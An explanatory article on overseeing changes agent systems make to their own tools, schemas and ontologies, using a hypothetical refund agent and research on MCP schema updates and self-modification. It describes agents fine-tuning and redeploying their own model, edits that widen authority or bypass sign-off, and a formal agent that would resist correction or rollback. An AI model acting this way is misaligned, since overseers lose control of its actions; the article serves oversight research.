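# Oversight of Changes an Agent System Makes to Its Own Tools, Schemas and Ontology

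## The parts of an agent system that can be edited

An AI agent is a computer system in which a language model chooses actions, such as looking up records, editing files, sending messages or moving money, often over many steps with nobody watching each one. The model only produces text. Software around it, which engineers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions and reports back what happened. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses a broader definition, "Agent = Model + Harness", in which the harness is everything outside the model, including prompts and sandboxes. Together, the model, harness, instructions, tools, stored knowledge, permissions and logs make up an agent system.

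Most of an agent system is text and code that someone can edit in minutes, without retraining the model. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, treats the agent as a software system that needs maintenance like any other, and points out that a change to a prompt, a model or an interface can affect behaviour that developers had already accepted. Some agents write and revise their own tools, and some companies run a second program that revises the agent. Such edits can expand what the agent can do without changing the model's weights or the agent's list of permissions. Overseers have to decide which edits to check and what to examine in each, and both decisions depend on which part changes.

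### A retailer's agent, part by part

In a hypothetical case, a retailer uses an agent to answer complaints and gives it a tool, `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`, with a limit of 200 dollars per call. The tool's input schema rejects any amount over the limit, so the agent passes larger cases to an employee. A separate approval rule requires an employee to sign off on anything the system classes as a refund of more than 200 dollars, however it is issued.

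| Part | What it is | In the retailer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers inside the language model that training has set | The general ability to read a complaint and choose a response |
| Instructions | Text that reaches the model with every request | "Look up the order before offering a refund" |
| Tool definition | What the model reads about a tool: name, description, input schema | The entry for `issue_refund` and its two arguments |
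| Handler | The code that runs when the agent calls the tool | A program that checks the order and contacts the payment company |
| Skill | A reusable procedure, in text or script, that the model loads when a task needs it | The steps for a parcel that arrives damaged |
| Data schema | The tables, fields and types in which the system stores its records | An orders table with a field for the price paid |
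| Ontology | A formal list of the kinds of things the system recognises and the relations between them | "A refund is a kind of payment to a customer" |
| Permissions and approval rules | What the enforcing software lets the agent do directly, and what needs a person's consent | Refunds up to 200 dollars go through; larger ones wait |

Papers differ in how they divide an agent system into parts. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) describes an agent by its weights, system prompt, tool schemas and skills. It leaves out handlers, data schemas and ontologies, although an edit to any of them can change what a refund does. *Harness^2* (2026) divides an editable harness into eight components and stores each as a file, so that every edit is a diff, a line-by-line record of the text removed and added. Two of the components set limits. The guardrails file holds hard constraints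 as text, which the model reads on every call and may misapply. A plugin is code that runs inside the tool loop whatever the model decides, and it "enforces a behavior rather than instructs it". But plugins are editable files too, so a program allowed to edit every component could rewrite the limits.

Permissions are also distinct from sandboxes. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) sorts an agent's actions into those it may take automatically, those that require approval and those that are off limits. A sandbox is the technical boundary around the running process. Either can fail without the other. For example, the retailer's sign-off rule does not help if a process has escaped its sandbox and can reach the payment system by another route.

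### The path of a tool call

Suppose a customer writes that an 80-dollar lamp arrived broken. Before the model reads the message, the harness gathers the tool definitions. Many systems do this through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets programs called servers offer tools to agents. In the MCP overview, the application that runs the agent is the host, and it keeps one client for each server. The client sends a `tools/list` request, the server returns its definitions, and the host combines the definitions from all its servers into one registry. This registry is the agent's action vocabulary, the set of actions it can request at that moment.

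The model receives the definitions together with the instructions and the complaint, and replies with a structured request. In the format described in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the request has an identifier, the tool's name (here `issue_refund`) and an input object (here containing the order number and 80). No money has moved yet, because "the model never runs anything on its own" (Anthropic, *How tool use works*). For tools that a developer defines, the model receives only the schema and any result that comes back, not the handler's code.

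Next the harness checks whether the call is permitted, and for a sensitive action it may pause for a person's approval. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, recommends that a human always be able to refuse one. If the request passes, the client sends it to the server as a `tools/call` message, and the server validates the arguments and starts the handler. The retailer's handler finds the order in the table that the data schema defines and compares 80 dollars with the price paid. It classifies the payment as a refund, using the ontology's terms, and determines that no sign-off is required. Then it instructs the payment company, using the retailer's credentials, and stores a record. The result returns to the model, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

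The specification makes the server responsible for validation, so whoever supplies a tool both writes and enforces its schema, unless the client runs its own check. Tool definitions may also carry labels, for instance that a tool only reads data or that it can destroy data. In a March post, Model Context Protocol (2026) stressed that these labels are hints, and that a client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts.

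### What an input schema accepts

MCP tools state their arguments in a language named JSON Schema. For the refund tool the schema could read:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 200 }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

A schema represents a set of inputs. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a working draft towards a formal standard, describes a validator as a process that determines whether each input belongs to that set, and forbids it to consult anything besides the schema and the input. So the retailer can write "at most 200" into the schema but not "at most what this customer paid". Checking the second limit requires looking up the order, so the handler has to do it.

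The last line of the schema, `additionalProperties: false`, rules out any field that the schema doesn't mention. According to JSON Schema's *object*, such fields are allowed by default. With the line in place, a refund request that adds a field `note` fails validation. Deleting the line allows `note` and any other extra field. An extra field has an effect only if the handler reads it, which can't be determined from the schema.

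An argument is optional unless the `required` list names it. Say the retailer starts selling in Canada and adds an optional argument `currency`, with "USD" as its default. A request that omits the currency is valid, and would be even without the default. JSON Schema's *Annotations* lists `default` among the keywords that describe a schema without affecting validation, and a validator does not fill in the missing value. The handler has to do that, and a careless programmer might have it use the currency of the customer's card instead. Omitting an argument therefore leaves some discretion to the handler. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *SchemaCaps*, account for this by reasoning about "effective values". An argument's effective value is the value in the call if there is one, otherwise the default that the schema declares, otherwise a symbol meaning that the server decides. They treat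 an explicit `null` as a value, not as an omission.

### Permission and authority

The only refund entry in the retailer's permission list allows the agent to call `issue_refund` for up to 200 dollars, but the agent can give away more by making several calls. In the handler the retailer wrote, the only limit on total refunds is the amount the customer paid. On a 600-dollar order, the agent can therefore refund the full price in three 200-dollar calls, each of which is within its permission and doesn't trigger the sign-off rule.

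Computer security describes this gap with the terms *permission* and *authority*. In *Paradigm Regained* (2003), Miller and Shapiro use *permission* for the actions a program may perform on objects it can access directly, and *authority* for all the effects it may cause, directly or through other programs. In their example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read it, and that authority depends partly on Alice's behaviour. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) proposes formal definitions of both terms for a small programming language.

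The retailer's agent is in Bob's position. It has permission to call a tool, and the handler's behaviour determines what authority over money that permission gives it. Rewriting the handler to allow only one refund per order reduces the agent's authority over the 600-dollar order to 200 dollars, while rewriting it to pay into any account increases that authority. Neither change alters the permission list. In *Permity*, a mailing-list thread on these terms, Alan Karp replied to Nicol (2026) that a caller's authority changes when the object it invokes changes its behaviour, even though the permission does not.

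Miller and Shapiro describe two ways a reviewer could put an upper limit on an agent's authority. The reviewer can reason from the arrangement of permissions alone, which means assuming the worst of every program involved. For the retailer, that would mean assuming the agent can cause anything the handler's payment credentials allow, which is safe but nearly useless. Or the reviewer can take the programs' behaviour into account and get a much tighter limit, but that limit holds only for the code the reviewer read, so an edit to the handler puts it in doubt.

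A change is a widening if it lets an agent make a call or cause an effect that it could not before. Ameur and colleagues use "authority" more narrowly than Miller and Shapiro do, to mean the set of calls that a tool's schema and the user's policy accept, which is closer to permission. Their method cannot detect a change in the handler's behaviour if the schema stays the same.

### Where the edits come from

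Some edits come from the agent itself. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* (2026) distinguishes four ways agents change themselves: they refine their parameters on data they generated, store experience in memory, create and improve tools, or reorganise their workflow. After handling fifty damaged parcels, the retailer's agent might save a skill for such cases or write a new tool that looks up the order and issues the refund in one step.

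In other systems, a separate program does the editing. Wang and Qi built a platform that reads the execution traces of deployed agents, classifies the failures and maps each to a remedy: a new system prompt, a corrected tool definition, an updated skill or a fine-tuned model. In their running example, an airline agent cancels bookings without asking. The platform adds "confirm before any cancellation" to the prompt without a human writing the change, a second language model approves the edit, and the new prompt goes live. Such programs can be limited to editing certain parts of a system. The optimiser in *HERA* (2026) may add, remove or revise prompts, memory management, skills, control logic and the harness's own tools, but it cannot change the scoring rules, the execution budgets or the implementations of the tools that act on the environment. In the retailer example, it could rewrite the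 advice on when to refund but not the handler that issues the refund. It is disputed whether a system edited by such a program counts as having modified itself.

The remaining source is the outside supplier. The retailer may not have written `issue_refund`; the payment company might offer it through an MCP server and improve it from time to time. Ameur and colleagues describe MCP servers as ordinary software packages with new releases every few days. Across 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 packages, they counted 1,197 cases in which a tool's input schema changed, 1,110 of them in third-party servers. They sampled official and much-downloaded packages, so the count does not give a rate for servers in general. A tool can change while the agent is working, because the specification allows a server's tool list to change over time. It recommends that servers notify clients that have subscribed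 to such notices. Since the July 2026 revision, which Model Context Protocol (2026) called the largest since launch, a client may also keep using a stored copy of the list until the lifetime stated by the server runs out. An agent can therefore work for a while from a definition that the supplier has already replaced.

A supplier's update belongs with the other two kinds of edit because it alters the same parts and goes through the same checks. It is not self-modification, though, since neither the agent nor anything acting for it wrote the change. If the cap in the refund schema rises from 200 to 500 dollars, the agent can request the same new calls whether the agent, an optimiser or the payment company raised it. A gate, meaning a check outside the agent that decides whether an edit takes effect, can compare the old schema with the new one without knowing who wrote either. Authorship matters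 more for the handler, because the retailer can read code that its own agent wrote, whereas a supplier's handler may run on the supplier's machines, where the retailer can't see it. An edit can also involve more than one source. An agent with permission to install or update servers writes no code when it does so, but it chooses which supplier's edit takes effect.

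## Which edits count as self-modification

Researchers use *self-modification* for changes as different as retraining a model and adding one line to its instructions, and they disagree about which of these changes need review. Four tests are common: whether the edit changes the model's weights, whether it changes the agent's future behaviour, whether it changes the agent's permissions or authority, and whether it is easy to undo. These tests often give opposite results for edits to tools, schemas and ontologies.

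Suppose a program that improves the retailer's refund agent makes four edits:

- It rewords the description of `issue_refund` from "Refund a customer" to "Refund a customer promptly when an item arrives damaged".
- It adds an optional argument, `pay_to`, with matching handler code, so that the agent can send a refund to an account other than the card the customer used.
- It creates a batch tool, `issue_refunds`, which takes a list of orders and runs the existing refund handler on each, with the same 200-dollar limit per refund.
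- It moves goodwill payments in the ontology from "refund" to "discount". The agent makes these payments with a separate, uncapped tool, and the rule that an employee must sign off on refunds over 200 dollars no longer covers them.

| Edit | Do the weights change? | Does future behaviour change? | Does permission or authority grow? | Is it costly to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reworded description | No | Yes, if the model now refunds more readily | No | No |
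| Optional argument `pay_to` | No | Yes, once the agent uses it | Yes, both | No |
| Batch tool | No | Yes, once the agent uses it | Permission grows; authority may not | No |
| Reclassified payment | No | Perhaps not: the agent may send the same calls | Authority grows; the permission list stays the same | No |

Researchers also disagree about who has to make the edit. Wang and Qi use the term self-improvement even though their platform writes the change rather than the agent. In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study changes that the agent itself proposes. The retailer's edits fit only Wang and Qi's broader usage, but the four tests apply regardless of who wrote an edit because they concern what it does.

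### Changes to the weights

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, a September 2026 paper from the AI security company Irregular, has the narrowest definition. It defines self-modification as an agent changing the deployed model without being explicitly told to train it, update its weights or deploy a replacement.

Researchers saw an agent modify itself while fixing another application. They used one open-weights model, whose weights users can run and alter themselves, for two jobs in the same system. One copy powered a coding agent, and another powered an application that translated plain-language requests into an invented query language. The application initially got every test query wrong. The researchers told the coding agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle the queries correctly. They did not mention training, but the agent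 had access to the training tools, the weights and the deployment path for new models. The agent traced the fault to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version, which also replaced the model behind its own future instances.

Agents proposed fine-tuning more often when they had access to weights and training tools, and less often when the application code offered an obvious fix. They were less reliable at completing the whole update than at proposing it. The researchers had supplied everything needed for fine-tuning, so the experiment shows that an ordinary maintenance request can lead to such an update, but not how often it would in a company's own systems.

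Changes to weights belong in a separate category mainly because of their consequences. Irregular showed that an updated model could reproduce sensitive information without access to the original source, and that retraining could remove a refusal the model had learned. Both changes reached every service that used the shared model. As Tallam (2026) writes in *Layered Mutability*, "A change to weights alters the interpreter of the instruction." A reviewer can read a changed instruction line by line, but has to test the updated model to learn what a weight update did.

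Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, turns the distinction into a scale of risk, rating choosing or combining existing skills as low risk, writing new skills as medium, an agent's edits to its own system prompt as high, and fine-tuning as very high. Roitman would keep weight updates out of production systems and have a person review each new skill before it enters the permanent library.

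Under a strict weights test, none of the retailer's four edits counts as self-modification, not even the two that let the agent pay out money in new ways. Roitman's own example of an agent outgrowing its role also involves no retraining. A customer service agent writes itself a skill for sending bulk email, which its designers never meant it to have. Even in Irregular's experiment, the agent could change the weights only because it already had the tools and the deployment path. A review of what the agent could do would have found the problem before training began.

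### Changes in future behaviour

Tayebati and colleagues count an agent's revisions to its operating instructions as self-modification, even though the weights stay fixed. In their system, the agent can write a new rule for itself, but a program outside the agent decides whether to keep it. Their results support their view that such small edits deserve scrutiny. The program rejected 383 proposed rules after replaying earlier sessions, and 211 of these had helped with the failure that prompted them but damaged something that used to work.

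*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also defines its subject broadly, as a system that repeatedly modifies its own components in a closed loop. This definition excludes an agent that simply stores every interaction, but includes one that selects what to remember.

Only the behaviour test catches the reworded description. The word "promptly" doesn't allow any new calls, but it may lead the model to refund customers it would previously have referred to an employee. If the agent handles thousands of complaints a week, these refunds could cost the retailer more than a new argument the agent rarely uses.

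Self-modification is hard to identify from an agent's behaviour, which changes all the time. An agent acts differently when a customer adds a sentence or a new order enters the database, and nobody would call that self-modification. One way to address this is to compare rules of behaviour instead of individual actions. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a function from everything that has happened so far to the next action. On that definition, a standard learning algorithm follows a single policy and never modifies itself, even though its choices shift with experience.

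That makes the concept precise, but a change can still be hard to detect. Language models give varying answers to the same input, and when Wang and Qi ran an unchanged agent twice, 8% of the tasks had different results. A reviewer therefore has to separate the effect of an edit from ordinary variation, using a limited set of test tasks.

An edit can also remove an approval step without changing the agent's behaviour, as the reclassified payment shows. Suppose the agent never reads the ontology and requests a 500-dollar goodwill payment exactly as it did last month. The request used to wait for an employee's sign-off and now goes through without it. Comparing the agent's choices before and after the edit would show no difference. Tests of the outcome would show one only if they checked for the sign-off, because a customer who receives 500 dollars looks like a successful case. Tayebati and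 colleagues acknowledge that their measures cover task performance, although they say that permission signals could go through the same check.

### Changes in permission or authority

A retailer could instead judge an edit by what the agent can now do rather than how it is likely to act. In *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) separate three things an edit can change: competence (what the agent can work out), affordance (which actions its software lets it express) and authority (which effects the surrounding system will permit). They argue that better competence does not justify extending authority. A record of completed tasks suggests that an agent will use its powers effectively, but not that it will resist a malicious instruction hidden in a customer's message. The agent may also have produced the record itself, in the same session that would benefit from it.

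In their model, a user's grant sets a ceiling *B*, the full set of effects the agent may ever have under that grant. The system can shrink the agent's active authority at any time and expand it when specified evidence arrives, but a monitor outside the agent applies the same limit at every step:

active authority = proposed authority ∩ *B*

Only a new grant from the user can replace *B*. If the retailer's ceiling allows refunds only to the original card, the monitor refuses a payment to another account even after the schema starts accepting `pay_to`. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires a separately authorised step to change the ceiling. It also notes that many learned changes do not affect authorisation, but some make an old evaluation inapplicable; for example, a genuine test of version 17 of a harness may not cover version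 18.

Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *AgentRiskBOM*, apply the idea to routine reviews. They keep an inventory of each agent's tools, permissions, approval gates and credentials, and call changes in it "agentic authority drift". When they inserted 33 changes into the inventories of 13 open-source agents, their software identified the type of change every time. Because they altered the inventories directly, they did not test whether the software would notice an unrecorded change. The inventory's main groups of fields also don't include one for an ontology, so an otherwise accurate inventory could omit the reclassified payment.

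The authority test is attractive because it directs reviewers to edits that create new ways to do damage. The reworded description passes the test, and the rule that Ameur and colleagues propose for tool updates likewise lets an approval survive a change of description. But an agent can do plenty of harm with the authority it already has. Zhang and Zhang address this by adding a second condition to each grant, a list of the kinds of change it may survive. Any other change suspends the grant, even if every effect stays below the ceiling. A change matters here if the changed part can influence an action the monitor protects, as a tool's description plainly can. The retailer would then have to decide in advance whether to allow rewordings, which brings back much of the work the authority test was supposed to save.

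The batch tool gives the agent a new permission by adding a name to its action vocabulary. In Miller and Shapiro's sense, the agent's authority may be no greater, since it could already issue the same refunds one at a time. Its authority does grow if a safeguard counts calls, such as a limit of twenty refund calls an hour. Ameur and colleagues avoid the question of which to measure by treating every added tool as new authority, which is simple and means asking for approval even when it may not be necessary.

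Authority is also harder to establish than the formula suggests. Zhang and Zhang prove that changes to an agent cannot push its effects past the ceiling, but the proof assumes that the monitor's account of each request covers everything the request will do. An unnoticed edit to a handler can break that assumption. Some changes in authority also happen outside the agent. Zhang and Zhang count only the model and harness as the agent. They put the conditions under which a system enforces its rules in a separate category, context. The reclassified payment arguably belongs in that category, so it may not strictly be self-modification, but it can make the retailer's original approval out of date just as self-modification can.

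### Edits that nobody can cheaply undo

Wang and Qi decide which of their platform's changes need human involvement by how hard each change is to reverse. If the platform has kept the old version, it can restore it. Otherwise, someone or something must build a replacement, which has to pass the same verifier that approved the faulty change.

One platform's rule lets a change go live without human sign-off when the old version is on file and the platform has measured how well its verifier, often another language model, agrees with a trusted reference. Edits to prompts, tool schemas and skills may go live this way. Weight updates still need human sign-off, even though the platform keeps the previous version, because the only verifier available for them is a learned judge of a kind that can fail without any visible error.

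The retailer can store all four edits as files, so it can restore the earlier text of each in seconds. Wang and Qi don't discuss ontologies or handlers, but by the same reasoning the retailer could accept all four edits once it had measured its verifier.

The rule is appealing largely for practical reasons. A company that runs hundreds of agents cannot have an employee read every failure and approve every repair, and a mistake does less harm if the change can be reversed exactly. The rule also applies the same standard to weights and text. A fine-tuned model with no saved predecessor needs sign-off because nobody can restore the old model, whether or not weights deserve special status.

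### Whether reversibility is enough

The `pay_to` argument puts Wang and Qi in direct conflict with Ameur and colleagues. Refunds might keep failing because customers' cards have expired. The improvement program then adds `pay_to`, more test refunds succeed, and a verifier with adequate measured strength approves the edit. With the old schema on file, Wang and Qi's rule lets the new one go live without anyone having to read it.

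Ameur and colleagues hold that an approval should remain valid after a schema change only if the change allows no new value for any argument that carries authority. Adding a `pay_to` field to a schema that rejected unknown fields fails this test, because the field could previously only be absent and can now name any account. Their software would suspend the tool and ask the person who delegated the task whether to approve the change, restrict the accounts the agent may name, or refuse.

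Wang and Qi note in their list of remedies that undoing a tool edit, such as by restoring an old schema, does not reverse the calls already made. They say a platform must track the effects of those calls, such as an issued refund, at the point where the tool acts. In their tests of prompt edits, a deployed change altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation, and no rollback could repair those outcomes.

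Rollback also depends on someone noticing a problem. Wang and Qi measure a verifier by how well it judges whether the agent completed its task. An agent with `pay_to` can still make every call it could before, and it now succeeds in some cases where it used to fail. A verifier could therefore agree with the reference on every test task and still not show where else the agent can now send money.

The agent may also keep some of an edit's effects after the edit is reversed. Tallam tested this with a small language model whose written self-description called for careful, qualified answers. Tallam replaced that text with one calling for quick, decisive answers, let the agent build up memories of users who rewarded speed, and then restored the original text but left the memories in place. A second model scored the decisiveness of the answers at 2.0 originally, 7.0 after the edit and the new memories,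 and 5.4 after the restoration. About two-thirds of the shift remained ((5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68).

This was one small experiment with five evaluation tasks, and it concerned a self-description, not a tool. Wang and Qi found no such residue when they restored a saved prompt, but in their case only the prompt had changed. The retailer's agent would be closer to Tallam's case if it had saved notes or skills that recommended other payment accounts while `pay_to` was available. Restoring the schema would block those calls, but the notes would remain and could affect later decisions.

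Part of the dispute comes from different assumptions about what can go wrong. Wang and Qi exclude adversarial and misaligned agents and consider only the honest mistake of admitting a bad change. Ameur and colleagues also plan for an attacker who plants an instruction in text the agent reads. A refund agent regularly reads text from strangers who want money, so the retailer cannot reasonably ignore that attacker.

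Ameur and colleagues' rule would have required 645 new approvals in the releases they studied, and they warn that so many requests encourage people to approve without reading. They have not measured how many of the requests a user would find unnecessary. An employee who approves everything is no better than the automated judge that always gives the same verdict and therefore scores exactly zero on Wang and Qi's scale.

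The case for asking for approval is stronger, though, for widening edits. Wang and Qi tested only prompt edits from start to finish, and they based their verdict on tool schemas on their definitions, not a separate experiment. Those definitions cover whether the old text can be restored and whether tasks succeed, but not which new calls an edit makes possible. The retailer could let reversible edits run unattended if they allow no new calls or effects, and require separate approval if they do, however good the test results are.

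A ceiling like Zhang and Zhang's would let it automate more. Even the `pay_to` schema could go live without much risk if a monitor refused payments to any account except the original card and the improvement program could not edit that monitor. But the monitor would need its own fixed definition of a refund. If it looked up the term in the ontology that the program can edit, moving goodwill payments to another category would also change the ceiling.

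### A formal model of self-modification

Everitt and colleagues ask when a perfectly rational agent, free to modify itself however it liked, would avoid doing so harmfully. In the ordinary model, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives an observation from its environment. They add a second component to each action, so that at every step the agent picks both an action on the world, from a finite set, and the name of the policy that will choose its next action. If it picks the name of its current policy, it makes no modification. In a variant, the agent picks the utility function that its next version will pursue. A utility function assigns a score to each possible history.

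Whether the agent modifies itself depends on how it values its options. The authors compare three kinds of value function:

| Value function | Utility function that scores the future | Policy it assumes will act later | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one the agent will have by then | Either current or future | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
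| Realistic | The current one | The one the agent actually selects | Avoids harmful changes |

For an agent with the realistic value function, the value of an action is:

value = expected [ current utility of the next step + γ × value of what the chosen successor will do, by current utility ]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later results less weight. The ignorant version replaces the chosen successor with the current policy, as if the agent could not change. The hedonistic version scores each step with the utility function the agent will have after its modification.

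The paper illustrates the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent send a command that sets its own utility function to the maximum score, whatever happens on the board. A hedonistic agent sends the command because its future self will then be fully satisfied. A realistic agent sees that its future self would have no reason to play well, which is a loss by its current utility function. An ignorant agent doesn't account for the effect on its later choices, so it may damage itself by accident.

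Their main theorem applies to the realistic agent when its first policy is optimal and neither its utility function nor its predictions about observations depend on its self-modifications. However often this agent changes its policy, each action it actually takes is worth as much by the original utility function as the action its first policy would have chosen. The proof is by contradiction. If a successor acted worse after some observation, that observation would have a positive probability, so choosing the successor would have a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, and an optimal agent would not choose it.

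The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices can lead to. In other situations, a later policy may act badly. The guarantee also assumes that the original utility function is the right one. Language-model agents do not choose actions by solving this equation, so the theorem describes an ideal agent and its guarantee does not extend to them.

### Tools and vocabulary in the formal model

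The definition of this model fixes both the set of world actions and the map from names to policies. The agent may choose among the named policies as often as it likes, but it cannot add a world action or make an existing name refer to a different policy.

The reworded description fits the model fairly well, because the text can be treated as part of the agent's policy, with a different policy name for each wording. The batch tool and the `pay_to` argument do not fit, because each adds requests that the original set of actions lacks. A modeller could avoid this problem by including in that set, from the start, every string the agent might ever send, up to some length. A call to a tool that does not exist would then return an error, and creating the tool would be an ordinary action on the world that changes the response to later calls. The reclassified payment can be treated the same way,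 since an identical request has a different result after the edit.

With that workaround, however, the theorem does not limit these edits, because it protects only the agent's goals and its way of choosing actions, and the tools are now part of the environment. Everitt and colleagues similarly note that their result does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the program that reports the state of the game. Without changing its goals, a realistic refund agent whose utility function counted satisfied customers and ignored sign-offs would create `pay_to`, or reclassify goodwill payments, whenever it expected that to satisfy more customers.

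The fixed map from names to policies also matters. The paper suggests computer programs as names and a program interpreter as the map. In a language-model agent, the instructions and tool definitions are the closest equivalent of the program, and the weights and harness act as the interpreter. When Irregular's coding agent replaced its own model, it changed what every stored instruction would lead future instances to do. The theorem assumes that the agent knows how each modification will affect its later behaviour, which an agent that fine-tunes its model does not know. The paper recommends relaxing this assumption in future work.

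The model also leaves out changes that anyone else makes to the agent, so it covers the retailer's improvement program only if that program counts as part of the agent. Everitt and colleagues do say that the realistic agent would resist if its designers had specified the wrong utility function and tried to correct it. The agent judges any successor by its current goals, so it would rate one with different goals as worse, whether the agent or its owner chose it. The reasoning that keeps such an agent from making harmful changes to itself would therefore also give it a motive to prevent a rollback, if it could edit the software that performs one.

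## How a backward-compatible tool update widens what an agent can do

Developers usually judge a tool update by whether it breaks anything. They aim for backward-compatible changes, which keep every previously valid call valid, and the easiest way to add a feature without breaking existing calls is to make the new argument optional. *MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) studied 9,273 versions of 515 MCP servers and found that adding an optional argument was among the six most common kinds of change.

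A language model may use a new argument as soon as it appears in the tool definition, whereas an ordinary program that calls the tool keeps sending the same requests until a programmer rewrites it. When Liu and colleagues added minimum and maximum price arguments to a train-ticket tool, GPT-5.4 set both to zero in a task that never mentioned price, and found no trains.

The `pay_to` argument could reach the retailer in this way if the payment company supplies `issue_refund` and makes `pay_to` optional. The retailer's tests would pass because every old request still works. The retailer needs a different comparison of the two schemas to catch the new destination for refunds, and Ameur and colleagues define one.

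### Old calls and new values

Let [S] be the set of calls that a schema S accepts. An update from S to S′ is backward compatible when [S] ⊆ [S′], meaning that S′ accepts every call S did. This condition puts no upper limit on [S′], so it would hold even if S′ accepted every possible input. It also fails for some updates that only restrict the agent. If the payment company lowers the cap from 200 dollars to 100, the agent's old 150-dollar requests stop working.

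Compatibility and authority are therefore separate questions, and a change to the refund tool can have any combination of answers:

| | No new value for an argument that carries authority | A new value for an argument that carries authority |
|---|---|---|
| Every old call stays valid | Add an optional `note` to the customer | Add an optional `pay_to` |
| Some old calls fail | Lower the cap from 200 dollars to 100 | Add a required `pay_to` |

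In the bottom right case, old requests fail because they don't name an account, and new requests can name any account. A developer who reviews only breaking changes would review this one but not the version where naming an account is optional, even though both give the agent the same new power.

### Coordinates and effective values

Ameur and colleagues propose a comparison that works on *coordinates*, the places in a call where a value can vary. Each declared argument is a coordinate, including nested ones such as the path of each file in a list. Every object in the schema also has an extra coordinate, written ★, for all the fields the schema does not declare.

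At each coordinate, the method checks the effective value and writes ⊥ where the call and the schema leave the choice to the server. Defaults that the server's owner sets in a configuration file, or that the handler computes, also count as ⊥ because they do not appear in the schema. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) gives an example of such a hidden choice in GitHub's MCP server, where a request that gave only a name for a new code repository created a public repository in version 1.3.0 and a private one in version 1.4.0.

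An update can also allow ⊥ where it was impossible before. Suppose the payment company makes `amount` optional and has the handler refund the full price when the amount is missing. All the old calls stay valid, and the schema still gives 200 dollars as the maximum. But the agent can now request a 600-dollar refund in one call by leaving out the amount, and only the retailer's separate sign-off rule could prevent this. Comparing the two maximums would miss the change. Comparing effective values would reveal it, because the old schema allowed only 0 to 200 and the new one also allows ⊥.

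For `pay_to`, the comparison looks like this:

| Coordinate | Effective values before | Effective values after |
|---|---|---|
| `order_id` | Any string | Any string |
| `amount` | 0 to 200 | 0 to 200 |
| `pay_to` | ⊥ only | ⊥ or any string |
| ★ (other fields) | None allowed | None allowed |

The old schema is a closed object, one that rejects undeclared fields. An open object accepts them with any value.

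Without the ★ coordinate, a supplier could introduce `pay_to` in two releases, neither of which would look like an expansion. The first release deletes the line that closes the object to undeclared arguments, and a comparison of declared arguments shows no change. The second release declares `pay_to` as a string, which looks like a restriction because the open object would also have accepted a number or a list there. When the comparison includes ★, the first release counts as an expansion.

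This leaves a gap for tools whose schemas were open from the start. If the retailer had approved an open version of `issue_refund`, the schema would have accepted `pay_to` all along, and the handler would have ignored it. Declaring the argument later doesn't make the schema accept any new inputs, so the comparison does not flag the change, even though money can now go somewhere new. Even the Model Context Protocol specification, which recommends closed schemas for tools that take no arguments, uses an open schema in its sample tool for adding two numbers.

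### Arguments that carry authority

Only some new values warrant asking the user. Ameur and colleagues call an argument *authority-bearing* if its value can change what the tool acts on, where it sends data, which person or organisation it acts for, or how it runs. Search filters, page numbers and free text do not qualify. By this test, `order_id` and `pay_to` are authority-bearing, but `note` is not.

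The `amount` argument fits none of the four descriptions well, but a retailer would want to know about a higher cap. The retailer could label `amount` as authority-bearing anyway, or rely on the method's default, which treats every unlabelled argument as if it carried authority. In either case, the labels come from the client's side and never from the supplier, who could mark `pay_to` as harmless or give it an innocent-sounding name.

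The definition then needs one more piece of notation. Let K be the set of authority-bearing coordinates together with every ★. For a schema S, π_K[S] is the set of all combinations of effective values that the coordinates in K can take across the calls that S accepts. An update from S to S′ is *non-amplifying* when

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S]

An update passes the test if every combination possible after it was also possible before. Adding `pay_to` fails because an 80-dollar refund to a named account was not possible before. Adding `note` passes if the client has labelled it harmless, even though the agent can now make a call it could not make before.

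Compatibility requires the new schema to accept everything the old one accepted, while non-amplification requires it to accept nothing more on the coordinates that matter. Their rule for when an approval survives an update is based on the non-amplification test.

### Desktop Commander and the choice of shell

Desktop Commander is an MCP server that lets an agent run terminal commands on a user's computer. In version 0.1.34, its `execute_command` tool accepted a command and a time limit and rejected any other argument. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument, `shell`, that could be any string. A shell is the program that interprets commands, and the same command can mean different things in different shells. Ameur and colleagues point out that a user's rules about commands in one shell no longer determine what can run once the agent chooses the shell.

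The developers disclosed the `shell` argument in Desktop Commander's release notes, *DesktopCommanderMCP v0.1.35*, and presented it as a convenience for people who switch between PowerShell and Command Prompt. The same release began to block some dangerous commands by default, so a user who read the notes could reasonably have taken the update for a security improvement. Glama's *schemas.ts*, a copy of later source code in a directory of MCP servers, still includes `shell`, as an optional string with no restriction on its value.

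For a user with no rules about commands, the change was probably small, because a command can start another shell by itself. Desktop Commander's developers also warned in the README that terminal commands could reach files outside the allowed folders. The change matters most to a user who had restricted the `command` argument, because the new argument can undermine that restriction even though every old call stays valid.

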